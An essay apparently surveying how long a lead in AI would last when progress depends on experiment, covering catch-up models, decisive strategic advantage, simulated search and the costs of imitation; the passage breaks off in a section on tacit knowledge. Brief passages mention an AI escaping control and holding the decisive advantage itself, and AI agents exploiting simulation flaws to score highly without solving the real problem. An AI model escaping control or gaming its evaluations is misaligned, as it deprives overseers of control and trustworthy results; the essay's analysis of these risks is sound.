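# How long a lead in AI lasts when progress depends on experiment

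## What is a capability lead, and when would it be decisive?

A capability lead is the advantage a developer has when its best system can do more than anyone else's. Such leads are common in the history of technology, and most have been temporary. Others copy the work or develop it independently, and the pioneer keeps some profit and prestige. In artificial intelligence (AI), the competitors are a few companies, the leading ones mostly American and Chinese, backed by their governments. Some writers expect AI to be different. They think whoever first builds systems far more capable than people could stay ahead long enough to make its advantage permanent, either by overpowering rivals or by building a defence that no rival could penetrate.

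That expectation holds only if a lead lasts long enough for its holder to do something irreversible with it. How long it lasts depends on how developers find new capabilities and how quickly others can acquire them.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The claim that one developer is "six months ahead" of another can mean several things. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries racing towards advanced AI and distinguishes three measures of a lead. The capability gap is how much more the leader's best system can do than the follower's, on some stated measure. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped today.

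Suppose the leader's system scores 100 on some test, the follower's scores 88, and both gain two points a month. The gap is 12 points. The lag is six months, because the leader was at 88 six months ago. It is tempting to conclude that the follower would also need six months to catch a leader who stopped, and that would be true if the follower made all its progress alone at a steady pace. In Gan's model it makes part of its progress through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, and this part shrinks as there is less left to learn. Say the follower's own research brings 0.4 points a month, while diffusion closes two-fifteenths of the remaining gap each month, which is 1.6 points at the start. After six months the follower is still 3.7 points short and gaining less than a point a month. It draws level after about twelve months, twice the calendar lag. In general

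T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where T is the catch-up time, G the gap when the leader stops, δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a the follower's own speed. The more a follower has been living off the leader's discoveries, the longer its catch-up time is relative to its lag.

Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. In Gan's full model, computing power ("compute") doubles every six months. A follower that is six months behind and depends mostly on diffusion needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. A follower equally far behind but with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the example illustrates a mechanism but is not a measurement of real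 countries.

A given lag also means a wider capability gap when progress speeds up. In the same scenario, the leader takes 18 months to get from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outdoes human scientists in every field. It covers half the distance in the first 15 months and the other half in the last three. A follower three months behind at the end therefore faces as wide a gap as one 15 months behind would have faced at month 15.

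### The argument that a lead could be final

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for advantages that would let an AI project "achieve complete world domination". A project with this advantage has a large enough lead to prevent all rivals from ever catching up. Bostrom treats whether it would choose to do so as a separate question.

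The case that AI will give someone such an advantage needs four premises:

1. Someone gets ahead.
2. The lead lasts long enough for its holder to gain a large capability gap.
3. The holder can turn that gap into power over rivals.
4. Rivals can neither catch up nor retaliate in the meantime.

Some project is always ahead, but its lead may not be decisive. Bostrom argues that imitation holds back the leader and helps those behind. In his table of twentieth-century technology races, the nearest laggard was between one month and five years late. But he also gives an example in which a modest head start is enough. In it, a project needs a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence (a system far beyond the best human minds), and it starts six months before its nearest rival. It takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving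 itself, and only three more to finish. The leader therefore finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has become enormous. Had progress been steady over the year, the rival would have been halfway to strong superintelligence when the leader finished.

Bostrom and Gan disagree about what happens when the follower is far behind. In Gan's model, a wider gap always gives the follower more to learn from, so the effect of diffusion grows with the lead. Bostrom thought that a follower who dropped too far back might be unable to use the leader's discoveries at all, much as a cyclist loses the shelter of the riders in front. If he is right, a lead could become too wide for imitation to close. Neither has measurements on this point.

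In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and the ground war ended after 100 hours. If AI progress turns explosive, he writes, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months might separate roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear forces, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

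The Gulf War is only partial evidence for this. It shows that a gap of decades in weapons already in the field can win a war against a country without nuclear arms. The dispute is over whether a lead of a year or two in AI would produce such a gap, and someone would still have to design, test and build the weapons. Aschenbrenner does not expect an American lead to last by default, because he thinks China could steal the key algorithms or a finished model unless American companies improve their security. He also values a lead because it allows time for safety work. A country could spend six months making its systems safe without losing its lead if its rivals needed two years to catch up, but not if they needed two months.

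Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argues that the United States should keep China from getting millions of advanced chips. If that worked, only America and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, says it is unclear whether that world would last, but because AI can help to make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic was more confident in a pitch to investors, where it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later rounds.

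*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes that pitch as one of the sources for what it calls the "dominance doctrine". In the paper's reconstruction, any lead grows by itself once AI does AI research. The leader develops weapons with its lead, then uses or threatens force to shut down every other programme. The paper adds that the doctrine assumes the leader can control what it has built.

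### Why a lead might fall short

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask whether racing would benefit even the likely winner. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task.) They describe progress as a series of capability levels and find it plausible that an AI's owner would have to be many levels ahead to dominate a rival, for example at level 30 when the rival is at level 15. Advocates of racing seem to assume that, at some level, a lead of one level would be enough.

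Nuclear weapons are a large part of the reason a lead in AI might not be decisive. A rival that can still destroy the leader's cities is not at the leader's mercy, however poor its AI. The leader might need new kinds of weapons or far better strategic decisions to remove that threat. Military strength may also depend mainly on having large numbers of drones and other hardware, which robotics cannot yet produce fast enough.

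Opening so wide a gap is also hard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to diminishing returns on extra compute and data, which make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. A follower can also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of the leader's, or steal the leader's model. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would keep out the best-resourced states. And a government that believes it is about to be dominated has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres first. This last objection seems the most awkward for the argument, because it gets stronger as the leader gets closer to success.

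They do not regard any of this as conclusive, since AI might help companies to secure their systems, and better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns. In their illustrative table of payoffs, the value of racing while the other side holds back falls only from 4 to 3, which makes it equal to mutual restraint. They also consider an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system quickly builds a better one, and argue that the faster it happens, the likelier it is that nobody stays in control of the result. That is a good reason for a government not to want the race, but a weaker reason to think that the lead would fail, since an AI system that had escaped control might hold the decisive advantage itself.

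The two sides disagree less about the size of the lead than they seem to. Aschenbrenner's "mere months" are enough only if progress is explosive, and in an explosion a few months might well cover fifteen levels. Years earlier, in a comment on Katja Grace's reading-group thread *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had agreed that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) disputes the need for such speed and argues that gradual progress could be enough. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) rejects what he calls the "durable lead assumption", arguing that AI capabilities spread within months. These writers disagree mostly about how much capability a month of lead adds and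 how quickly imitators catch up.

### Experiment and reasoning

Both depend on where new capabilities come from. Deduction means reaching a result by reasoning from what is already known, without new tests. Empirical search means finding what works by running tests, because nobody can predict the results well enough to skip the tests. Most research mixes the two, and the proportions strongly affect how long a lead lasts.

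If progress comes mainly from deduction, its pace depends almost entirely on speed of thought. A developer whose AI thinks a thousand times faster than its rivals' researchers could get through twenty years of reasoning in about a week, in secret, and widen its lead before anyone could respond. If progress depends on experiment, fast thinking still helps to choose the next test, but it doesn't make the test run faster. A training run ties up chips for weeks, and a drug trial can't finish until its patients have been treated and observed. The leader also has to run all the tests that fail, whereas a follower who learns what worked can skip most of them. So experiment tends to slow the leader down and reduce the follower's work, and both effects shorten the lead.

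Deduction would not make a lead safe, because rivals can reason too. Bostrom mentions two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers had both ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, so the British lead was respectable but lasted only a few years.

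AI research seems to depend heavily on experiment. Amodei says companies own many more chips than their headline models needed, and use the rest to develop ideas and sometimes to train larger models, some of which take more than one try to get right. The research group Forethought still takes seriously the possibility that a lead could widen very quickly. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the first systems able to do all of AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with no new chips, though it counts the fixed supply of compute as one of two major obstacles.

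### A defence that has to stay ahead

A lead can also be used purely for defence. Suppose the leader builds an AI system to guard against attacks by other AI systems by repairing software, watching for engineered viruses and intercepting missiles. The system has to stay ahead of every attacker, including those who start years after it is switched on, and the attackers choose where to strike. Falling behind a sufficiently dangerous attacker even once could do irreversible damage, whereas a company can fall behind its competitors for a few months and recover.

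Gan's model assigns each country's AI programme some risk of causing a global catastrophe, and the total risk depends heavily on what happens when the first country reaches the finish. One assumption is that the danger then ends, for example because that country steps in with a defence. The other is that the second country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too. If both countries pause for 24 months and then carry on, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under the first assumption and 79% under the second. The inputs are illustrative, including a 75% risk from a single country developing at full speed, so only the contrast is informative. Gan states explicitly that the model assumes the protective effect of finishing first rather than deriving it.

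Even a small chance of failure adds up over a long enough period. A defence with a 2% chance each year of losing to some attacker has only about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. The defender could avoid this risk by preventing everyone else from developing the means of attack, but that would take a decisive strategic advantage, which depends on all four premises. Otherwise, the defender has to find each new weakness before an attacker does. Where weaknesses can be found only by testing, an attacker who started well behind may happen to try the right thing first.

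## How much of discovery has to come from experiment?

Hardly anyone thinks an AI system could discover everything without running experiments, but people disagree about how many it could skip and how much faster it could run the rest. Both factors limit how quickly a leader in AI can get further ahead.

### The case for thinking more and testing less

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make the case for skipping tests in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online companion to their book. They first concede that minds that think a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. If a shopping trip takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, and no car could cut it below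 an hour.

But they think the part that nobody can hurry is smaller than it looks, because a good enough reasoner can substitute thought for tests:

- It can reread old data, which may already contain the answer.
- It can look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick and unreliable ones in parallel.
- It can test many things at once and untangle the results afterwards, which pays if thinking is cheap.
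- It can build equipment that runs the experiments faster. Their example is to order one bacterium that carries the genes for a whole list of drugs, so that the laboratory handles one request instead of many.
- It can take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true.

They add that people already behave this way when tests are expensive. Programmers can test a change easily, so they try things constantly and fix what breaks. Engineers who build space probes think for much longer before launch, and they equip the probe with general-purpose instruments that they can repurpose from Earth.

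The list is more persuasive than the historical examples. Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, four years after Einstein completed the theory (Yudkowsky and Soares say eight). They argue that the wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. That is a good reason not to insist on new data when existing data is enough. But astronomers had to observe Mercury's orbit before Einstein could explain it. Gravity also suits this kind of reasoning unusually well, because a few equations cover an enormous range of cases.

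The Human Genome Project was supposed to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as an example of intelligent people attacking a bottleneck. It is one, but the project saved about 13% of the time and 10% of the money, and it did so by measuring the genome faster rather than deducing it.

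Later events fit their argument better. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. It also describes the opposite trend in medicine, known as Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards), in which the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug doubles roughly every nine years despite great advances in computational design. That cost has risen even though many clever people have worked on that bottleneck too.

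According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers gave the satellites of the Global Positioning System two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that did not. The engineers could practically cover both outcomes because there were only two. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties have 1,024 combinations, and few designs would work in all of them.

The forum post *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argues that practice is useful only for learning how a domain works. For example, someone who learned the rules of tic-tac-toe could see that the centre square is a good opening move without playing a game. In the comments, the post's author points to AlphaFold, the AI system that used data biologists already had to largely solve the problem of predicting how proteins fold.

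One commenter replies that no intelligence, however great, could play a particular pinball table expertly from a photograph, because the ball's path depends on worn bumpers and small irregularities that nobody has measured. An AI with good sensors could learn the table in far fewer games than a person, but it would still have to play some. The post's author answers that the laws of physics are much simpler than a pinball table and that everything carries evidence about them. That is true, but engineers rarely calculate directly from those laws. They use rougher models, as another commenter notes, and need experiments to fit them.

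Reasoning can replace an experiment when existing data already determine the answer. Those data are often enough to work out the basic laws governing a new technology, but they are much less likely to determine whether a particular alloy cracks or a particular drug damages the liver.

### A simulated search

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to calculate how much intelligence helps when experiments can't be skipped. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Luuk simulates searchers exploring an NK landscape, a type of puzzle from Stuart Kauffman's work on evolution. The puzzle has N switches, each on or off. The amount each switch adds to the total score depends on its own setting and the settings of K other switches.

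If K were zero, a searcher could find the best combination by setting each switch separately. When K is higher, flipping one switch changes how much the others contribute to the score. On such a "rugged" landscape, a change that would have helped earlier may now do harm, and the searcher can reach a point where no single flip improves the score even though much better combinations exist.

Luuk treats each of 100 switches as a hypothesis, which the searcher tests by flipping the switch. The searcher can't test some hypotheses until it has confirmed others, much as an engineer can't test a jet engine before someone has found a metal that survives the heat. Most versions also contain up to nine duds for every real hypothesis, and flipping a dud never improves the score. A test takes the same time however clever the searcher is. The searcher keeps the change if the score rises and has otherwise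 wasted the time.

A single number, b, stands for intelligence. It is the probability that the searcher picks the best hypothesis available; otherwise it picks at random. Suppose a fraction r of the available hypotheses would raise the score. The searcher succeeds for certain when it picks the best one, which happens with probability b, and succeeds with probability r when it guesses. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

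b + (1 − b)r

and on average it needs 1 / [b + (1 − b)r] tests for each success. Dividing a weaker searcher's average wait by a stronger one's gives the speed-up from intelligence:

M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

Luuk calls a searcher with b = 0.9 superintelligent and one with b = 0.1 regular. If one hypothesis in ten is good, M is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. If half are good, M is only 1.7, because guessing works well for both searchers. As r falls towards zero, guessing stops helping either of them, and M rises towards 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The superintelligent searcher is therefore at most nine times as fast, however hard the problem.

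The simulations agree with the formula. Over 100 runs of each of six scenarios, the superintelligent searcher finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the regular one. The advantage was smallest when the searcher started with most of the relevant knowledge and there were no duds. When Luuk added three duds for every real hypothesis, the regular searcher's time rose from 22 units to 98, while the superintelligent searcher's rose only from 12 to 13, so the advantage grew from 1.8 to 7.5. Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect explosive progress, because intelligence brings a large advantage only where the search is hard, and in the physical sciences a hard search usually also means slow tests.

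Even a perfect chooser, with b = 1, has to wait for the tests. It finished in 9.4 time units in a fast "digital" domain, where a test takes one unit, and in 902 units in a slow "physical" domain, where a test takes 100. The slow domain also had a more rugged landscape, but test time explains most of the difference, because the perfect chooser needed about nine tests, one after another, in each domain. The regular searcher took 90 units in the fast domain, a tenth of the perfect chooser's time in the slow one.

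The multipliers are more informative than the times about how long a lead lasts. The superintelligent searcher was 8.6 times as fast as the regular one in the fast domain and 8.9 times as fast in the slow one, so slow tests did not reduce its relative advantage. A follower that has to discover everything for itself gains nothing from slow tests. They shorten a lead only if the follower can use the extra time to learn what has already worked.

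### What the model assumes

The ceiling of nine is the ratio of two assumed values of b, 0.9 and 0.1. Nobody has measured b for a human scientist or for any AI system. Luuk also ran a searcher with b = 0.0009, which chooses almost entirely at random, and the superintelligent searcher was up to 82 times as fast as that one. In an unfamiliar field, human researchers might be closer to the near-random searcher than to the "regular" one.

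A more serious weakness of the bound is that the formula keeps b fixed as good hypotheses become rarer, so a regular searcher still goes straight to the best idea one time in ten even when only one idea in a million is any good. If the weaker searcher's insight failed completely on hard problems (b₂ = 0), M would be roughly b₁ / r, which is about 900 when one hypothesis in a thousand is good and grows without limit as good hypotheses become rarer. Luuk's claim that the maximum speed-up doesn't depend on how hard the problem is therefore holds only if difficulty doesn't affect people's ability to recognise good ideas, which seems unlikely.

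The model also rules out replacing tests with thought, which Yudkowsky and Soares think a superhuman reasoner would do. Each test gives a yes or no about one hypothesis, and the searcher runs one test at a time. Luuk acknowledges these limits, but replies that a new method of testing would itself need slow tests to validate it, and that more informative experiments would help only by a constant factor. But that factor could be very large. If one experiment could settle all nine of the perfect chooser's questions, and none of them depended on another, the 902 units would shrink to about 100. Luuk also grants that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out.

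Both sides could accept that the minimum time for a discovery is the number of tests that must be done one after another, multiplied by the time each test takes. Better judgment about what to try next eliminates wasted tests but can't reduce the time below that minimum. To lower the minimum, researchers have to find a shorter sequence of tests or a faster test.

Luuk's historical arguments are as open to question as those on the other side. He asks why Archimedes, whose mind was probably a match for Einstein's, did not discover relativity, and answers that too much was missing. Some of what he lists, such as planetary observations and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light, could not have come from thought alone. But he also lists algebraic notation and calculus, which a fast enough reasoner might have worked out. Luuk also points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson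 in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, but they kept working in the meantime. As with the eclipse, people can build on a theory long before it is confirmed.

### From proofs to vaccines

Fields differ greatly in how much they rely on experiment. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) relates the difficulty of automating a science to the resources needed to find out that an idea is wrong, and to how complete that evidence is. In mathematics, a program can check a proof within seconds. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and only estimates whether a new substance would be stable. Trying to make the substance can take months, and the result still needs interpreting.

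Discovery in mathematics depends little on experiment. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

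The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Testing it took about a day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks, which covered almost 1.5 million declarations and found no errors.

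Understanding the proof takes much longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. But other mathematicians can use the theorem in the meantime.

Mathematics also involves trial and error, but failed attempts use few resources. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis that failed but produced a smaller new result. DeBardeleben (2026) recounts in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published 372 families of results. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

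Even so, Alpöge's lead may have been small. Months earlier, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had begun sharing a 900-page draft proof written without AI. Other mathematicians were still working through it when Williams wrote. If the proof is correct, two very different efforts reached the same result by reasoning alone at nearly the same time.

Software is also quick to test, but the test may measure the wrong thing. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. Reed thinks this is a small example of a general problem. For most jobs, the record contains plenty of advice and commentary but hardly any data on the work itself, and the ability to learn well from a few examples doesn't help when there are none. Some of the data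 can't exist in advance; for example, nobody knows what customers will buy until they have the chance to buy it.

Reed warns readers to expect "bombastic claims", and this one is probably too strong for fields with good simulators or exact checks. Where the claim holds, a developer could not pull far ahead in secret, because it would have to release its systems to improve them.

Machine-learning research also happens inside computers, but its tests are slower, and the supply of computing power limits how many a developer can run. The best recent figures are OpenAI's, as reported by DeBardeleben. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every human workday, and each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than ever. More computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments, and more experiments do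 not always mean more progress.

Physical experiments are among the slowest, and the Covid-19 vaccines show how little of the development time design can take. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. The company shipped a first batch for trials 42 days after choosing the vaccine's sequence, and the first volunteer received a dose after 63 days, on 16 March, according to Pipeline Review's *Phase 3 study being conducted in collaboration with NIH and BARDA*.

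A second trial, comparing two doses, began in May. The final trial, with about 30,000 people, began in July and could not finish until enough volunteers had caught the disease. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports 94.1% efficacy, based on 196 cases. Reviewers at the US drug regulator, the FDA (2020), completed their assessment on 18 December. Moderna counts 11 months from sequence to authorisation, including all three phases of trials.

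The review ended 342 days after the sequence was published. An AI that could design a vaccine in one second would have saved two of those days. The design also depended on thinking done before those two days. *SARS-CoV-2–Specific Vaccine Candidates; the Contribution of Structural Vaccinology* credits the speed to three decades of earlier research, which meant that many laboratories already had the technology when the sequence came out.

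Someone on the side of Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the vaccine Moderna designed in January, before the first trial began, worked and was the one people received in December. A planner who trusted the design could have started vaccinating in the spring. But in January nobody had good grounds for that trust, since most candidate drugs fail. Still, the length of a test depends partly on how much certainty people demand. A desperate enough government might settle for less and move faster, at the risk of injecting millions of people with something useless or harmful.

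### When reasoning is plentiful

Several researchers asked in 2026 what would hold science back if AI made reasoning abundant. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations narrow them to forty. The programme chooses six to make, but there is instrument time for only two. More reasoning could easily raise the number of proposals to a million, but there would still be instrument time for only two materials.

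DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable agents would also get better at choosing what to test and at interpreting the results, and he accepts much of it. But he argues that reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made, or the authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf. The need for that authority is a constraint only where institutions insist on it, and a developer in a race might not.

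Tomašev and colleagues explain why old records and simulations can't fully replace experiments. Records show what happened under past conditions, which is often not enough to predict what would happen if someone changed those conditions. Simulations simplify the world, and AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that earn a high score without solving the real problem. The researchers would use both to discard weak ideas before anyone pays for an experiment.

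Some waiting is biological. Doctors need years of follow-up to judge a treatment for cancer or dementia, and a drought-resistant crop has to grow through at least one season in several climates. Better AI could even slow some medical trials by producing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, which would leave fewer people to recruit for each trial.

Rereading old data is also limited because much of the useful data was never published. Bisht and colleagues point to failed experiments, which journals seldom publish, and to tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing the work and do not write down. They also describe how chemists trained a machine-learning model on unpublished records of failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model then outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new ones. The old data held more than people had seen in it,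 as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but only a group with access to those records could have found it.

The most direct remedy is to make the tests faster. Tomašev and colleagues describe robotic laboratories that AI agents can use as a service, and software that finds suitable patients for trials. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to work best where the samples and procedures are standard, and to help less with large facilities or one-off observations. A leader with more of these laboratories than its rivals could run more tests, but it would have to build them first. The largest instruments, such as particle colliders, take years to build, so a developer might have no facility for its next experiment even if its AI had correctly identified which one to run.

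## Why is a finding usually cheaper to copy than to make?

Copying a finding usually takes less work than making it, mainly because the copier can skip most of the failed tests. A lead may still last, though, because the copier may learn of the finding late, and some findings are hard to use even for people who know roughly what they are.

### An illustrative model

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A leader runs one test at a time. Each test takes time t and succeeds with probability p. The leader needs 1/p tests on average for each advance, so its discovery interval, the average time between advances, is t/p.

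The follower makes the same advances by copying. It learns nothing about an advance until the leak delay, d, has passed. After that it has a fair idea of what worked, but it still has to settle the details by testing, and each of its tests succeeds with a higher probability, q. It is therefore behind by

lag = d + t/q

Dividing by the discovery interval converts the lag into a number of advances:

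lead in advances = (d + t/q) / (t/p) = dp/t + p/q

dp/t is the number of advances the leader makes while the secret is kept, and p/q is the number of tests the follower needs for each test the leader needed. If a test costs both of them the same, p/q is also the imitation cost ratio, which is the cost of copying an innovation divided by the cost of making it first.

Suppose p is 0.05 and q is 0.25. The leader then needs 20 tests for each advance and the follower needs four, so copying costs a fifth as much as discovery. The lead depends on the test time and the leak delay:

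| Time per test | Leak delay | Discovery interval | Follower's lag | Lead in advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 12 months | 200 months | 52 months | 0.26 |
| 1 month | 12 months | 20 months | 16 months | 0.8 |
| 0.1 month | 12 months | 2 months | 12.4 months | 6.2 |
| 0.1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 1.4 months | 0.7 |

Slower tests make the lead last longer but reduce the number of advances it covers. When a test takes ten months, the follower is more than four years behind, but the leader has probably found nothing new in that time. When a test takes three days, the follower is only about a year behind but lacks six advances. A leader in a slow field may sell a product for years without competition, but it can't build a large capability gap in that time. Its lead is therefore decisive only if a single advance is enough, as a new weapon might be.

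A lead depends more on secrecy as experiments get faster. Fast tests produce a large lead only if the leader also keeps its results secret through many discovery intervals. If the leak delay falls from 12 months to one month, a lead of 6.2 advances shrinks to 0.7.

Even the 6.2 is generous to the leader, because the follower in this model does nothing but copy. It waits a year to hear of an advance that it could have found in two months, on average, if it searched as well as the leader does. Two equally good searchers would stay roughly level without any copying. A large lead in a fast field therefore requires a follower that is worse at research, as well as a secret that holds. (The formula also ignores the time an advance has to wait while the follower is still copying an earlier one, but this is short as long as q is well above p.)

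### How secrets get out

Patents do little to deter most copiers. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) cites surveys in which only about 18% of American firms that do research seek any patent protection. Without it, innovators must earn back their investment during their lead time. Rivals learn by taking products apart, talking to the innovator's employees, reading publications and going to technical meetings.

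Jovanovic and Wang model an industry in which copying is free and an outsider's chance of picking up an idea is proportional to the number of firms that already use it. The idea spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as outsiders run out. The number of American car makers followed this pattern, rising from three in 1895 to more than 200 by 1910. If AI ideas spread this way, the leak delay would be longest when only one developer had the idea, and would shorten with each developer that copied it.

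Sometimes the innovator's own staff tell other firms about a finding. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven American steel companies that ran minimills, which make steel from scrap. At ten of them, engineers routinely traded know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct competitors, and expected favours in return. Von Hippel had added the eleventh because others in the industry described it as an exception. One firm kept a minor rolling technique secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, about half of what it cost a minimill to make a ton of ordinary wire rod. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting.

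The engineers refused to share anything that seemed vital to their own firm's position. The time minor improvements took to leak may therefore be a poor guide to how long a company could protect its most valuable discovery.

### Designs in which small errors are costly

The model assumes that a roughly correct account of what worked is a good starting point for copying it. This assumption holds less well for designs whose parts depend heavily on each other.

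Suppose a design consists of 100 choices and a copier gets five of them wrong. If each choice contributes to performance separately, the errors affect 5% of the contributions. If each contribution also depends on ten other choices, as on the rugged landscapes in Luuk's simulation, it is unaffected only when all eleven choices are right. The probability of that is about 0.95¹¹, or 57%, so the same five errors affect about 43% of the contributions.

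In *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, Rivkin (2000) used a model like this to explain why some successful business strategies remain unmatched even when anyone can study them. In the model, firms that tried to copy a whole strategy suffered "large penalties from small errors", while those that tried to improve their own strategy one step at a time soon got stuck, as Luuk's searchers could. According to *How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010), Rivkin held the copiers' skill at a fixed, imperfect level and found that their mistakes did more harm as complexity increased.

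It also matters how the designer arranges the connections between the parts. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, simulated 100 firms, each with 24 yes-or-no decisions divided into four modules. The firms improved their own designs for 100 rounds. Then the worst tenth began copying modules from the best tenth:

- When the modules were independent of each other, the copiers caught up completely by about round 325.
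- When there were a few connections between modules, the gap narrowed but never closed.
- When the connections ran everywhere, copying made the followers worse off, because the new modules clashed with the parts they had kept.

When followers could also copy the connections, the gap nearly closed in the second case but not in the third. In that case, followers still kept some modules that scored better on their own than the leader's modules did but fitted badly with the rest.

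A leader can't simply choose a tangled design for protection, though, because the design would also be harder for the leader to improve. In the same simulation, firms whose designs had connections everywhere did markedly worse during the first 100 rounds. IBM faced this trade-off with its System/360 computers. Their modular design sped up development, but it also let other companies sell compatible equipment that competed with IBM's.

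These results probably overstate how well complexity protects a leader. Ethiraj and colleagues switched off the firms' own improvements once copying began, so a follower with a nearly working copy could not fix it by trial and error. Csaszar and Siggelkow found that copying can also help a stuck firm by moving it away from its current practices to a new starting point for its search. And complexity gives no protection if the follower can make a perfect copy. A trained AI model is extremely intricate, but it is stored as a file, so someone who steals the file has a perfect copy.

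Complexity may be more useful to a leader that wants to repeat its own success. Rivkin's follow-up, *Reproducing Knowledge*, compares a firm that repeats its strategy in a new place with a rival that tries to imitate it. Both find simple strategies easy to reproduce and very intricate ones hard. The originator has the greatest advantage at moderate complexity, provided it knows more than the rival about why the original worked.

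### Skills that nobody wrote down

Some of what a copier needs to know is never written down. The need for this tacit knowledge has slowed the copying of inventions from lasers to nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement that physicists at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated it. The physicists found that a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy extremely slowly (it has a high "Q"), which would make sapphire a good material for mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. Groups at several Western universities tried to confirm this, but until 1999 the highest Q they measured was about an eighth of the best Russian figure.

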